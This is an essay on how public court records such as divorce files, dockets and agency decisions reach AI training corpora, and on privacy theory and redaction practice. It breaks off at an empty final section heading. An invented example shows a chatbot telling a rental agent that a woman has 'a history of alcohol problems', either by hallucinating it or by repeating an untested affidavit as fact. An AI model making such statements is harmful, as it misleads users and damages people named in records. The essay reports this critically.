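# Court filings and other sensitive public records in AI training data

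## Why a record can be public and still sensitive

A public record is a document that the law lets anyone inspect, such as an arrest log, a property deed or a court docket (the running list of filings and orders in a case). Many public records contain details that the people in them would tell few others, such as their debts, illnesses, accusations against them or the names of their children. Obituaries and posts on open internet forums lack that legal status, but they raise the same difficulty because anyone can read them, even though their authors usually had a small audience in mind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that can include all of these. AI search tools also fetch such pages when a user asks about someone by name.

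The legal scholar Diamantis writes in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that American privacy law long divided personal information into public and private and put almost no limits on the use of public information. European law, by contrast, still protects personal data after publication. A single court file shows why the American division makes people uneasy.

### One file, from the shelf to the chatbot

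This case is invented. In 2004 Carol Denby files for divorce in an American county court, without a lawyer. Her petition gives her address and the names and ages of her two children. Her financial statement lists her salary, her bank and a credit-card debt. Her husband wants custody and swears in an affidavit that she drinks. She responds with a letter from her doctor about treatment for depression, which does not mention alcohol. The couple then settle, the judge signs the agreement, and nobody rules on whether the husband's accusation is true. The clerk shelves the folder, which anyone may ask to see, though few people do.

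In 2015 the county scans its old files and posts them on a website that needs no password. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches, saves the Denby file along with billions of other pages. An AI company downloads the crawl and adds it to a training corpus, the text from which a language model learns. In 2026 a rental agent types Denby's name and town into a chatbot and asks whether she would make a reliable tenant. The answer includes the phrase "a history of alcohol problems".

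In this story, anyone could read the folder from the day Denby filed it, its text never changed, and nobody broke into anything or leaked a secret.

Court filings often reach the open web indirectly. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, federal rules generally require courts to make filings as available online as they are at the courthouse, once the filing lawyer or party has removed identifiers such as social security numbers. A few categories with a lot of personal information stay off the internet. The rest are available through PACER, a federal system that requires an account and charges fees, so an ordinary crawler cannot copy them. But RECAP, a free archive, republishes documents that PACER users have already bought. State courts, which handle nearly all divorces and evictions, set their own rules, which vary widely.

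### Why courts are open

Open courts began as a check on judges. Bailey and Burkell, in *Revisiting the Open Court Principle in an Era of Online Publication*, trace the idea through the work of William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist. He wanted everyone to be able to go to court, courts to apply the same law to all, and every subject to be able to find out what that law was. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that judges could commit injustice unchecked wherever they worked in secret. "Publicity is the very soul of justice," he wrote, in a passage that the Supreme Court of Canada later adopted.

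Sealing court records can also lead to deaths. In October 2000 nine-year-old Gus Barber died on a hunting trip in Montana when his mother released the safety on her Remington Model 700 rifle and the gun fired. Twelve years earlier and 85 miles away, a rifle of the same model had gone off in a boy's hands and shot his brother in both legs. That family sued, and a federal court sealed the record, which included evidence that Remington had known of the defect for decades. "Had there not been secrecy, Gus might be alive," his father said in an interview for *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026).

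American law makes sealing court records difficult in principle. In most federal circuits, a party must show a compelling interest in secrecy, and the judge must explain the decision on the record, document by document. To study what judges do in practice, Engstrom and colleagues used machine-learning tools to analyze the dockets of more than 2 million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2011, then read over 600 orders by hand. Judges granted around 90% of motions to seal. Half of the orders did not cite the governing standard, and most of the others cited the wrong one. In about three quarters of the requests, the other side neither objected nor expressly joined in, so no one argued for public access.

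Those cases are old, and federal civil suits differ greatly from county divorces. Still, the numbers should worry anyone who wants to solve the privacy problem by giving judges and clerks more discretion to close files. They also suggest that protection now goes to litigants whose lawyers know to ask for it, and not to people like Carol Denby, who did not know she could ask.

Court files contain much more than the judge's reasons. Bailey and Burkell note that files in family cases regularly include addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth, details about children and account statements, while those in personal injury cases include medical histories. A bank or doctor holding the same papers would have to keep them confidential. Public hospitals and schools are also accountable to the public, yet nobody concludes that individual patients' charts or pupils' reports should be open. Bailey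 and Burkell infer that openness, which began as a way to watch officials, now exposes private details about parties and witnesses without adding much accountability. They would keep those details confidential by default in online records.

Their argument is persuasive for account statements and children's birth dates, but weaker for the substance of a dispute. Someone who suspects that a county's judges penalise mothers who have had psychiatric treatment needs to know which mothers had it and how the judges ruled. That person usually does not need the names, but a newspaper reporting on one scandalous case may.

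### Practical obscurity

As long as files were on paper, courts could leave this conflict mostly unresolved. To read the Denby folder, a stranger had to know that the case existed and which county it was in, travel there during opening hours, ask a clerk for the folder and read it in front of other people. Lawyers call the protection that comes from this effort "practical obscurity". As Bailey and Burkell acknowledge, the same effort also kept ordinary people from reading judgments and learning the law.

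The US Supreme Court gave the idea legal weight in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, had asked the FBI for its "rap sheets" on members of the Medico family, whose business was dominated by crime figures, according to the Pennsylvania Crime Commission. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in custody, compiled from records across the country. About 24 million people had one, according to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case. The requesters sued in 1979. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, according to the Reporters Committee, Charles Medico was the only brother still alive. The FBI had released the files on the dead but still refused to release his.

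Every entry on Charles Medico's rap sheet was open to the public at some time and place in a local justice system. Partly for that reason, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the FBI's claim that the sheet fell under a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. The Supreme Court reversed. The Department of Justice, which had won the case, explained the reasoning to federal officials in *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989). The Court observed that if the entries had been "freely available", the reporters who requested the sheet would have had no reason to invoke the Act. A compilation of scattered, hard-to-find facts therefore carries a privacy interest of its own, even if each fact is public somewhere.

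The Court weighed that interest against the public's interest in disclosure, which it defined narrowly. Under the Act, it counted only information that shows how an agency does its job, and a private citizen's arrests show nothing directly about the FBI's conduct. The justices granted that the public had some interest in the criminal history of a man alleged to have had improper dealings with a congressman, but held that this kind of interest did not count under the Act. They also refused to consider who was asking or why, so a reporter was treated like any other third party. The FBI could therefore withhold rap sheets as a category, without weighing individual cases.

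The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests because it interprets a statute about federal agencies. It gave Medico no power to close a county court's files, and it places no duty on a company that copies those files from the web. Privacy is also unstable when it depends on how hard a fact is to find. Once counties post the same entries online, the information in the compiled sheet is no longer hard to find, and the interest that the Court protected shrinks as search improves.

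Hartzog and Stutzman argue in *The Case for Online Obscurity* that information can remain obscure after it is posted online. They call information obscure when it lacks one or more of four things that a reader needs to discover or understand it: visibility to search engines, access without a password or similar barrier, identification of the person concerned, and clarity about what the material means. On this view, obscurity comes in degrees. Denby's scanned file, as first posted, has no barrier and carries her name, but if the scans are images that search engines cannot read, few strangers will find them. A stranger who does find them faces forty pages of legal forms. If someone asks about Denby by name, a chatbot can remove both obstacles by summarizing the forms in a plain sentence. Hartzog and Stutzman also propose a duty, which courts or contracts might impose, for recipients to keep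 information roughly as obscure as they found it when they pass it on. An AI company that trained on the Denby file would have trouble meeting this duty unless its product declined to discuss her.

### Contextual integrity

How hard a record is to find is a poor guide to who should find it. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) addresses this with a theory of privacy that builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the idea that different areas of social life distribute goods by different rules. She argued that such rules also apply to information. People expect different rules in a clinic, among friends and in court.

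Contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) holds that a flow respects privacy when it follows the legitimate informational norms of its setting and violates privacy when it breaks them. She sees no merit in secrecy for its own sake. Tenants lose no privacy when they tell landlords about their finances, and neither do taxpayers when they report their earnings, because both flows are appropriate. She also doesn't think a notice and a consent box make a practice acceptable regardless of what the practice involves.

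A complete norm has five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. The information type is the kind of fact involved, such as a diagnosis or an address. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as in confidence, for a fee, under a court order, or on request. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives the example of patients who accept that their doctor may share medical details with a specialist but would be shocked if the doctor sold those details to a marketing company. The subject, sender and information type are the same in both cases, but the recipient is different and the transmission principle changes from confidence to sale.

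To test for a breach, one fills in all five values for the established practice, fills them in again for the new one and compares. Differences can be easy to miss. People who defend a street camera often say that its subjects are in public, where any passer-by can see them. But passers-by can be seen in return, Nissenbaum points out, and the person behind the camera cannot, so a principle of reciprocity has gone. She suggests the same comparison for court records whenever someone defends online posting on the ground that "public is public". Researchers have since built tests of language models on the five parameters. For the Denby file the comparison comes out like this:

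| Parameter | Paper file, 2004 | Online docket, 2015 | Chatbot answer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Carol Denby, as a party to a divorce | The same | Carol Denby, as a would-be tenant |
| Sender | The court clerk | The court's website, then anyone who copies it | An AI company, through its product |
| Recipient | Someone who came to the counter | Anyone with a browser, and crawlers | Anyone who asks about her, here a rental agent |
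| Information type | The whole file, with the accusation beside her reply | The same pages, now open to copying and indexing | One sentence, without the reply or the settlement |
| Transmission principle | On request, in person, one file at a time | Automatic, in bulk, with nobody to ask | In answer to a question about her, perhaps with no source |

Posting the file online changed three of the five values, and by the time the rental agent reads the answer, all five have changed. Even the subject has changed, because the theory describes people by their roles. Denby handed over her doctor's letter as a mother in a custody dispute, and the agent is judging her as a tenant.

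A new flow of information that doesn't match the old norm is suspect, but not necessarily wrong. *Information Flows in Online Court Records*, a 2013 talk by Hood and Nissenbaum about American court files, treats entrenched norms as defaults that a new flow may override if it is more effective at serving the "ends, purposes, and values" of the context. For courts, those ends include resolving disputes fairly, keeping judges accountable and letting people know the law.

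Some digital flows pass this step easily. Putting judgments online lets people read the law without a trip to the courthouse. Bulk access to dockets, which looks alarming in the table, made the sealing study possible, because no team could have pulled 2 million paper folders. The study found that judges grant nine in ten requests for secrecy, which is the sort of thing open courts exist to expose. The agent learns nothing about the judge or the law from the chatbot's sentence about Denby, which only repeats an accusation that no court tested. The agent could reply that landlords have a legitimate interest in whom they let to, and the theory allows general moral and political considerations at this stage. But an untested accusation from a custody fight more than twenty years old is weak evidence for choosing a tenant.

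Hood and Nissenbaum thought a court could tag the parts of an electronic file and specify who may see each part and on what conditions, instead of opening or sealing the whole file. For Denby, this might mean leaving the docket and the judge's order open to everyone, requiring a request to see the affidavits, and limiting the bank details to the parties. They planned to test the idea by marking up selected records from RECAP. They were still designing the study when they gave the talk, so they presented no evidence on what tagging would cost or how often clerks would make mistakes.

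Some empirical evidence suggests that people's privacy expectations for a record do not depend only on whether it is public. In *Privacy of Public Data*, Martin and Nissenbaum treat the type of information as one of several factors in those expectations, and find that views about public records also depend on who sends and receives them. But survey answers cannot establish which expectations deserve protection, and much of the criticism of contextual integrity starts with that problem.

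### Objections to the theory

Because the test compares a new practice with an established one, it favours whatever people already do, even if that practice is poor. The paper system, for example, favoured lawyers, creditors and anyone who could pay someone to visit courthouses. Nissenbaum has conceded a presumption in favour of the status quo, but she answers that the test's second step allows a better flow to displace an old norm. That does not fully answer Diamantis's version of the objection, which is that norms change as disputes are settled. When companies win a privacy dispute, the contested practice continues, people get used to it, and it eventually becomes part of the background against which judges assess the next practice. Even when individuals win, companies bring the practice back in altered form. If chatbots answer questions about strangers' divorces for ten years, people may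 expect it by 2036. The defence has to be that only legitimate norms count and that the purposes of courts change more slowly than the habits of internet users, which works where those purposes are clear.

The norms for sharing information in a given context are often unclear, and one complaint about contextual integrity is that it doesn't settle whose norms count. Diamantis takes web search as his example. Contextual-integrity scholars compared search engines to public libraries and their users to researchers, and concluded that searches should be strongly confidential. Google could answer that its users are customers, or the product it offers advertisers, and websites and advertisers would describe them differently again. The theory's second step adds a long list of values, including autonomy, democracy, efficiency and security, but doesn't rank them. Diamantis cites the sociologist James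 Rule, who doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusions from the same facts, and Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on prevailing norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable groups. For example, norms based on what most people expect may do little to help sex workers or people with criminal records.

Contextual integrity suits courts better than it suits search engines. Nissenbaum contrasts a court of law, where norms govern behaviour in fine detail, with a social event, where they may be quite loose. Analysts can consult statutes, court rules and two centuries of argument about what open courts are for, so two analysts of the Denby file have more to agree on than two analysts of a social network. Diamantis objects to contextual integrity only as a rule for judges to apply in lawsuits between individuals and companies, and he allows that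 every rival theory may be worse. Using the theory's five parameters as a checklist is more modest. But when an AI developer fills in the checklist to decide what to train on, the context is described by the kind of well-funded company that Diamantis fears, with no opponent to challenge the description. A developer's contextual analysis therefore deserves more trust when outsiders can read and dispute it.

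Girdner (2025), the editor of Courthouse News Service, calls practical obscurity a slogan that court clerks adopted to shut out the press. His news service has spent nearly two decades and millions of dollars fighting limits on access, so he is a party to the dispute. In *Relativity*, he recalls that the Conference of State Court Administrators issued guidelines in 2002 that presumed records open and called for the same access online as at the courthouse. At the group's 2013 meeting, his reporters heard a Vermont justice say that someone who sees police lights at a neighbour's house at night should not be able to learn the reason from a laptop. The justice said the information was public but should not be that easy to get. Clerks later withheld new filings until they were redacted, restricted remote access to lawyers and officials, and confined the public to courthouse terminals during limited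 hours.

Court administrators have changed their tone since 2002. The Conference of State Court Administrators' *Court Data* (2019) still accepts that court records are public, but stresses the courts' authority to control the release of case data in light of privacy, cost, data integrity and technical limits. These are fair concerns, but a clerk who dislikes dealing with reporters could also use them as excuses to withhold records. The sealing figures make that suspicion more plausible, since they show how readily judges grant secrecy when nobody objects.

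Girdner's history nevertheless fits contextual integrity better than he might expect. Under the paper system, he writes, reporters could look through new pleadings as they crossed the clerk's counter, so the old files were obscure to nosy neighbours but accessible to the press. A clerk who delays reporters for the sake of "practical obscurity" departs from the established flow of information just as a crawler does, and must justify the departure by the purposes of the court. That justification will usually fail, because delay makes judges harder to watch. The Supreme Court's 1989 approach treats all requesters alike, so it cannot distinguish reporters from neighbours. Under a theory that considers the recipient separately, one can support quick access for reporters and still object to the rental agent's answer.

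### How a language model comes to make statements about a person

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set most of them during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A program cuts the training corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t.

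Training a model to predict the next word does not distinguish intimate text from ordinary text. It makes the same kind of adjustment to the model whether the word comes from an affidavit about a woman's drinking or from a recipe. Unless developers first remove or mask documents and passages, training treats names and addresses like any other text. In later stages, developers use example conversations and ratings of answers to make the model helpful in dialogue and to teach it to refuse some requests. These stages shape what the model will say more than what it has learned about the world.

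A trained model stores weights rather than documents, but it may still be able to reproduce particular passages or facts from its training data, which is called memorisation. A sentence that appears on thousands of pages is far more likely to be reproduced exactly than one that appeared once in a scanned county file. If the chatbot memorised "alcohol problems" from the husband's affidavit, taking down the county's website will not change the model.

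Many chatbots can also retrieve information by running a web search, fetching the pages they find and adding the text to the model's input along with the user's question. The model then summarises that text, so it can describe the Denby file even if the file was never in the training corpus. A page published this morning can appear in an answer this afternoon. If the county removes the file, or a search engine drops it from its results, chatbots can no longer retrieve it once stored copies are gone.

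The chatbot may also have had no source. A model produces likely text, which can be false. Given a woman's name, a divorce and a custody dispute, it may add a drinking problem, a lost custody battle or a conviction because stories with these details are common in its training data. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Deleting the county's file or filtering it out of the corpus cannot prevent a hallucination, because the file was not the source.

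The rental agent sees the same confidently worded sentence in all three cases. Links to sources suggest retrieval, and asking again with web search off can help rule it out, but neither check is conclusive. An answer can also combine these routes. A model may retrieve the correct file but attribute it to a different Carol Denby, or fill a gap in a partly memorized case with invented details. It may also retrieve the husband's affidavit and report his accusation as established fact. The document is then real and retrieval has worked as designed, but no court finding supports the claim about Denby.

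## The Pile of Law: court documents collected for training

American court text consists mostly of opinions and filings. An opinion is a judge's written explanation of a decision, and publishers have long printed opinions so that lawyers can cite them. A filing is anything the parties submit, from the opening complaint to sworn statements and exhibits such as medical letters. Open training corpora, which anyone can download and inspect, now contain both.

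### From PACER to a training corpus

Federal filings reach AI developers through people who pay PACER's fees. About 30,000 people use the RECAP browser extension, according to *Federal Cases and Filings* by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Whenever one of them buys a document, the extension sends a copy to the group's RECAP Archive, part of its free legal research website, CourtListener. Every night, the group's own programs also download the documents that district and bankruptcy clerks have marked as opinions or orders, which PACER provides for free. Some clients pay for whole collections. One, listed in Free Law Project's *Specialized Data Sets*, is $1.9 million worth of records from a bankruptcy court in southern Illinois, with the docket sheet and opening petition of every case from 2007 to 2017.

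According to Free Law Project, the archive holds hundreds of millions of docket entries and tens of millions of documents, and CourtListener also has over 10 million opinions. PACER does not include county divorce cases like Carol Denby's. But if she had appealed, the appeals court might have written an opinion that named her and repeated her husband's accusation, and CourtListener would probably have a copy.

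Developers can download Free Law Project's opinions and basic case information from its *Bulk Legal Data* files instead of crawling the site page by page. The group generates a new set every quarter. It has also worked with Harvard Law School's library to put a similar dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. The bulk files leave out the filings themselves, but programs can request those through an API.

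The other big supplier is Harvard's library, whose Caselaw Access Project digitised its printed American case law, about 6.8 million cases from 1658 to 2020. *Common Corpus* (2025), an open training corpus, takes 13.8 billion tokens from the Harvard collection and 22.6 billion from CourtListener. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, also draws on both suppliers. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) trained models on 8.3 million opinions from the Hugging Face dataset. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA had another company's model write 5.4 million summaries of cases from the Common Pile and added the summaries to its pretraining data.

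Court text appeals to these projects largely because it carries little copyright risk. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) screened a corpus of 132 million documents for copyright and contract problems, which they consider the most material and manageable legal risks. A complaint full of medical details can pass that kind of screening as easily as a statute. Kandpal and colleagues added a privacy step before training their models, but it masked only email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, so a name beside a diagnosis would remain in the text.

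### What the Pile of Law contains

*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022), from a Stanford team, examines court text as a source of privacy rules as well as training data. The collection contains about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text from 35 sources, roughly 30 billion words in 10 million documents. More than half came from CourtListener, which supplied about 79 gigabytes of opinions and 70 gigabytes of docket entries and filings, with the filings going back to 2018. The collection also has some 840,000 decisions on veterans' benefits, about 2,200 immigration decisions, contracts, statutes, transcripts, and well-rated threads from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal troubles and whose rules forbid identifying details.

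Henderson and colleagues then checked which filters five prominent pretraining papers (CCNet, C4, GPT-3, Gopher and the Pile) had reported. All five described removing duplicates, and four described some test of text quality. None reported a filter for what the Stanford team calls potentially sensitive information, meaning information that could violate a person's privacy interests. A developer may filter without reporting it, but then outsiders can't check the result.

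Henderson and colleagues propose borrowing rules on what to conceal from judges, legislators and agencies, who have spent decades weighing open records against harm to the people in them. Those debates took place mostly in public, whereas a few researchers usually choose a pretraining filter. The paper treats the legal rules as a minimum that most training corpora fail to meet, not as optimal. Using them answers part of the worry about a company drawing up its own contextual analysis, since opponents had a say in making the rules.

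### What different courts conceal

In an invented example, attorney Ruth Calder sues a hospital on behalf of Martin Osei, whose nine-year-old daughter Ada was harmed during surgery. The complaint includes Calder's office number, Ada's date of birth and Osei's bank account number. None of the jurisdictions that Henderson and colleagues surveyed normally publishes full birth dates or account numbers, but they differ on names. The survey focuses on parties, but Henderson and colleagues consider an attorney's name and office details identifying but not sensitive, so Calder's would stay visible unless a court removes all identifying information.

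| Where the case is heard | Ruth Calder, attorney | Martin Osei, adult litigant | Ada Osei, child |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court | Named | Named | Initials |
| US agency, if this were a benefits claim | Named | Usually masked | Masked in practice |
| Canadian court | Named | Named, unless a judge seals the details | Pseudonym or initials |
| Chinese court | Named | Named, unless the case is in an excluded class, such as mediation | Pseudonym |
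| German court, in the published judgment | Masked | Masked | Masked |

The American federal rule protects Ada less than it seems to. Her father's full name appears in the same paragraph as "his daughter A.O.", so anyone who knows the family can tell that the surgery was hers. A model trained on the complaint would learn from text that links his name to her surgery.

Jurisdictions differ more sharply on criminal records. US federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record, although filings must omit birth dates, identity numbers and home addresses. Canada lets most people apply to have a record closed after a period of good behaviour. Germany automatically seals nearly all records after a set time, and its courts have fined people for publicising sealed convictions. Juvenile criminal records get much stronger protection almost everywhere, though some US states leave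 them open.

American agencies often protect privacy more than American courts do. The Department of Justice keeps immigration applications from public view, and regulations restrict disclosure about asylum claims. Veterans' benefits decisions are published without names. In August 2006 the Department of Labor stopped naming claimants directly in the workers' compensation decisions it posts online. No law required the change, but some claimants had complained that their cases were too easy to find on the internet, and the department decided that the decisions could stay public without the names.

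US courts also apply some redaction rules to facts that are already public. A federal filing must leave out a litigant's full date of birth even if the date is on a voter roll. Henderson and colleagues take this as a reason to clean text from public web pages too.

### Filters learned from past decisions

Software can apply some of these rules. The team suggests that developers everywhere detect and mask children's names, birth dates, and account and identity numbers, and treat the US court rules as a minimum. Other decisions depend on circumstances that a list of forbidden words can't account for. For instance, a judge may let a plaintiff sue as "Jane Doe" because she alleges a sexual assault. The Pile of Law contains thousands of documents in which an official has already made such a choice, so the researchers tried to train a model to imitate those decisions.

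Their main test used the Board of Immigration Appeals, which publishes some decisions under an applicant's full name and others under initials. They split the decisions into paragraphs, masked every reference to the applicant, and trained a small language model to predict from the remaining text whether the Board had used initials. The model scored about 80% on F1, a measure that combines precision P (the share of its "use initials" predictions that were right) with recall R (the share of the Board's initialled paragraphs that it caught):

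F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 80% means that the model misses one in five of the paragraphs where the Board hid a name. This is a promising research result, but poor protection for an asylum seeker who has to rely on it.

To test what the model had learned, the researchers added a sentence to each of a set of short biographies from an unrelated dataset. The model became more likely to recommend a pseudonym when the sentence described an asylum claim or torture, and less likely when it described a crime. Both results match federal regulations, which restrict disclosure about asylum and torture claims and allow it in connection with criminal proceedings. But a further analysis found that general legal vocabulary also predicted the use of initials. The team concluded that some confounding remained, so the model may partly have learned the incidental wording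 of certain decisions.

In a second experiment, researchers took about 500 paragraphs containing "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe" and made 100 versions of each sentence, replacing the pseudonym with an ordinary name. A model trained on the Pile of Law favored the pseudonym more strongly than a standard model did, by about three points on a likelihood score, even after the researchers adjusted for its general tendency to predict "Jane Doe". This suggests that legal text contains information about when to use pseudonyms. It is weaker evidence that a model could filter out sensitive names, because favoring "Jane Doe" where a court used it is easier than deciding to hide a real name that a court left in.

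The researchers also ran a standard medical-privacy tool on two sets of disability decisions. It flagged almost every decision, since 99% contained dates and nearly all named a medical facility. But the agencies had made different choices about naming physicians, who were named in about 26% of the Department of Labor's decisions and 0.36% of the veterans' board's. Henderson and colleagues link this to fraud by physicians, which is more common in workers' compensation and gives the public more reason to know who signed the report. A tool that masks every doctor's name would remove this difference between the agencies.

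Despite its work on filters, the team applied almost none to its own dataset. It checked for social security numbers and otherwise left the text as the courts had published it. Legal writing depends heavily on names. The researchers give the example "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote", which is uninformative once software has masked both names. This is a good reason to keep the names of famous cases and judges, but a much weaker reason to keep Martin Osei's.

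### Where court rules fall short

Henderson and colleagues argue that parties to federal lawsuits have ample notice that their names and details will become public, and treat this notice as implied consent. But someone who sued in 2004 had notice only that strangers might read the file, not that a company would train a model on it. Britain has begun to treat the two uses separately. The National Archives' *Terms of use* for its judgments website allow anyone to reuse the text under an open licence, but require them to apply for a further free licence to run computational analysis on it.

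Software can also read text that people cannot see. In the United States, whoever files a document is responsible for redacting it, and a hurried lawyer may draw a black rectangle over a name in a PDF without deleting the text underneath. A program that extracts text for a corpus then copies the name. These failures are common enough that Free Law Project built a tool called X-Ray to find them in bulk. People without lawyers, like Denby, may not know that they have anything to redact. CourtListener searches for stray social security numbers, which have a recognisable format, but a child's name is harder to find this way because it looks like any other name.

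Choosing privacy rules is harder across national borders. The Pile of Law leaves each document under the rules of the place that produced it, which is sensible for an archive, but a chatbot has users in many countries and may have learned from several archives. *The German Commons* (2025), an open corpus for German-language models, includes about 230,000 decisions from a single collection of German court judgments, and German rules call for identifying details to be left out of judgments. A model trained on both corpora could repeat an American litigant's name to a user in Berlin, where a court would have withheld a German litigant's name. Henderson and colleagues suggest that developers could align a whole corpus with one jurisdiction's norms before training. Someone would still have to choose the jurisdiction, and under the German rule a model would lose many of the names that American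 lawyers use to refer to precedents.

The hardest problem to fix is that a judge can seal a file years after it went online. Free Law Project's bulk files are complete snapshots of the database, so anyone who downloaded one before the order still has the case. The Pile of Law team promises to update its copy when the original source removes a document, but that doesn't change the copies other people have already made or the weights of models already trained on them. A case deleted from the source collection can also remain as a paraphrase among NVIDIA's 5.4 million summaries, in a separate file with no link back to the original.

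### Removal requests and AI crawlers

Under Free Law Project's *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy*, last changed in July 2026, people who want a case hidden can send the group links to the pages, and it will generally add an instruction telling search engines not to list them. It deletes a public document only if a court orders it to. If the order calls for redaction or expungement (the erasing or sealing of a criminal record), staff generally replace names with initials or black boxes and add a note explaining the change. Free Law Project (2018) explained that it does not think a private organisation should decide which court records disappear. Judges readily grant secrecy when nobody objects, so an archive that also deleted files on request would probably make the public record worse.

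De-indexing restores some of the practical obscurity of the old folder, but it has to be done carefully. *Further Privacy Protections at CourtListener* (Lissner, 2012) describes how cases the site had hidden from search engines could still appear in search results, because its sitemap, a machine-readable list of every page, had the parties' names in the links. The site fixed this by telling search engines not to list the sitemap either.

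AI developers can bypass this protection without breaking any rule. The instruction concerns search results, and the removal policy has no provision for AI crawlers or training. A de-indexed case stays in the database, and the bulk files contain everything in the database on the day the group generates them. *Announcing Free Law Project's AI Policies* (Gao, 2026) introduced three AI policies in August, but they cover the group's own staff, developers and volunteers, not outside companies that collect its data.

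Free Law Project steers AI companies to official channels, some of them paid. Its *Legal APIs and Data* offers bulk files, a live copy of the database, and a connector that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT query CourtListener. OpenAI's logo appears on the group's website among the organisations it has worked with, with no description of what OpenAI receives. Assistants using the connector do not depend on a search engine, so a request that hid a case from Google in 2018 may do little to hide it from a chatbot in 2026 unless Free Law Project also screens the case out of the connector. The group's removal policy does not promise such screening.

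The archive has also deleted records in bulk because the federal courts do not allow people with PACER fee waivers to share what they download. Above the Law's *Nonprofit Forced To Delete Thousands Of Court Documents* (2022) recounts how Free Law Project had to remove thousands of documents that a researcher with a waiver had collected using its tools. So the courts do attach conditions to what happens to a record after someone obtains it, in this case to protect their fees.

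### The value of legal text

Most Americans with a legal problem cannot hire the kind of lawyer who would have warned Carol Denby about her doctor's letter. Some now turn to chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports on Amr Abouelmagd, who had no lawyer in a cross-border custody fight with his ex-wife and used ChatGPT to help write his motions. The case reached the Supreme Court, where he won an order from Justice Sonia Sotomayor. Such lawsuits burden the courts, according to the headline, but a person in his position is better off with a model that is trained on many judgments and can look up a case instead of inventing it. Gao gives people without lawyers as an example of those a made-up citation can mislead.

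Careless filtering would hurt both these users and legal researchers. Henderson and colleagues ran four filters for toxic language on sentences from Supreme Court opinions. All four rated a line from *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 decision that struck down bans on interracial marriage, as more toxic than a line from *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to the descendants of slaves. In *Loving*, the Court had quoted the racist statute in order to overturn it. A developer who deleted whole documents based on such scores could remove *Loving* from the training data while keeping *Dred Scott*.

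Much of this value lies in opinions, which explain the law, whereas filings hold most of the untested accusations and private exhibits. The Pile of Law offers a little evidence of what filings add to a model. On a test that asks for the correct legal holding of a case, the team's model, trained on a sample of the whole collection, scored 75.0. An existing model trained only on case law scored 78.5, and a general model scored 71.3. The comparison is rough, because the models had different vocabularies and the team suspected it had not trained its own for long enough, but it gives developers no reason to think they need the filings. Henderson and colleagues advise leaving out the docket documents where copyright is a concern, which would also remove the medical letters. Their reason is that the exhibits in one lawsuit over Dr. Seuss included entire books.

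## Courtsdesk: court data released for journalists and passed to an AI company

An American court has little control over a filing once someone has copied it into an open corpus. In England and Wales, the court service tried to keep some control by attaching conditions to the criminal court data it gave Courtsdesk, a small company with a search tool for journalists. Courtsdesk later gave some of the data to an AI company, and in November 2025 the court service told Courtsdesk to delete everything it held.

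### What Courtsdesk received

Almost all criminal cases in England and Wales start in magistrates' courts, which produce two documents that reporters rely on. A list shows who is due in court and on what charge. A register records what happened, including the outcome and any sentence. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, already sent both to accredited journalists, but reporters had to piece them together court by court.

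Courtsdesk began a pilot in June 2020 to turn these documents into a national news feed. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, had approved its purpose, according to the agreement that HMCTS (2021) signed to extend the pilot. HMCTS would supply each defendant's name, age, address and alleged offence, and usually a date of birth. Defendants' mobile numbers and email addresses have also appeared in court lists, according to Jaffa Law's *Courtsdesk and Data Protection*.

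In return, Courtsdesk agreed to serve only accredited journalists and HMCTS. It could charge for the service but not for copies of the documents. It could not pass the raw information to third parties, except to its lawyers for legal advice. It also had to destroy the data, and anything it made from them, within six months unless HMCTS authorised otherwise. These terms put what contextual integrity calls a transmission principle into a written agreement, since they allowed the information to be passed on only for use in reporting and for a limited time.

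Courtsdesk's chief executive, Leahy (2026), writes in *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* that more than 1,500 journalists at 39 media organisations came to use the service. By then the archive held 4.8 million records. It exposed some people's details but also protected other people's privacy, because Courtsdesk had linked the hearings in each case, so a reporter could see an order made months earlier that banned the press from naming a victim or a child. Courts often do not repeat such orders in later documents, and the archive flagged 261,525 cases that had them.

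The archive also showed how well the courts kept the press informed. By Leahy's count, HMCTS failed to publish both a list and a register on 45% of court days, and courts heard 1.6 million cases without telling the press in advance. Legal Cheek's *Blow for open justice* (2026) repeats another of Leahy's figures, that HMCTS's own records were accurate only 4.2% of the time. MPs quoted this figure in Parliament without explaining what counted as accurate, so it is weaker evidence than the other two.

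### The order to delete

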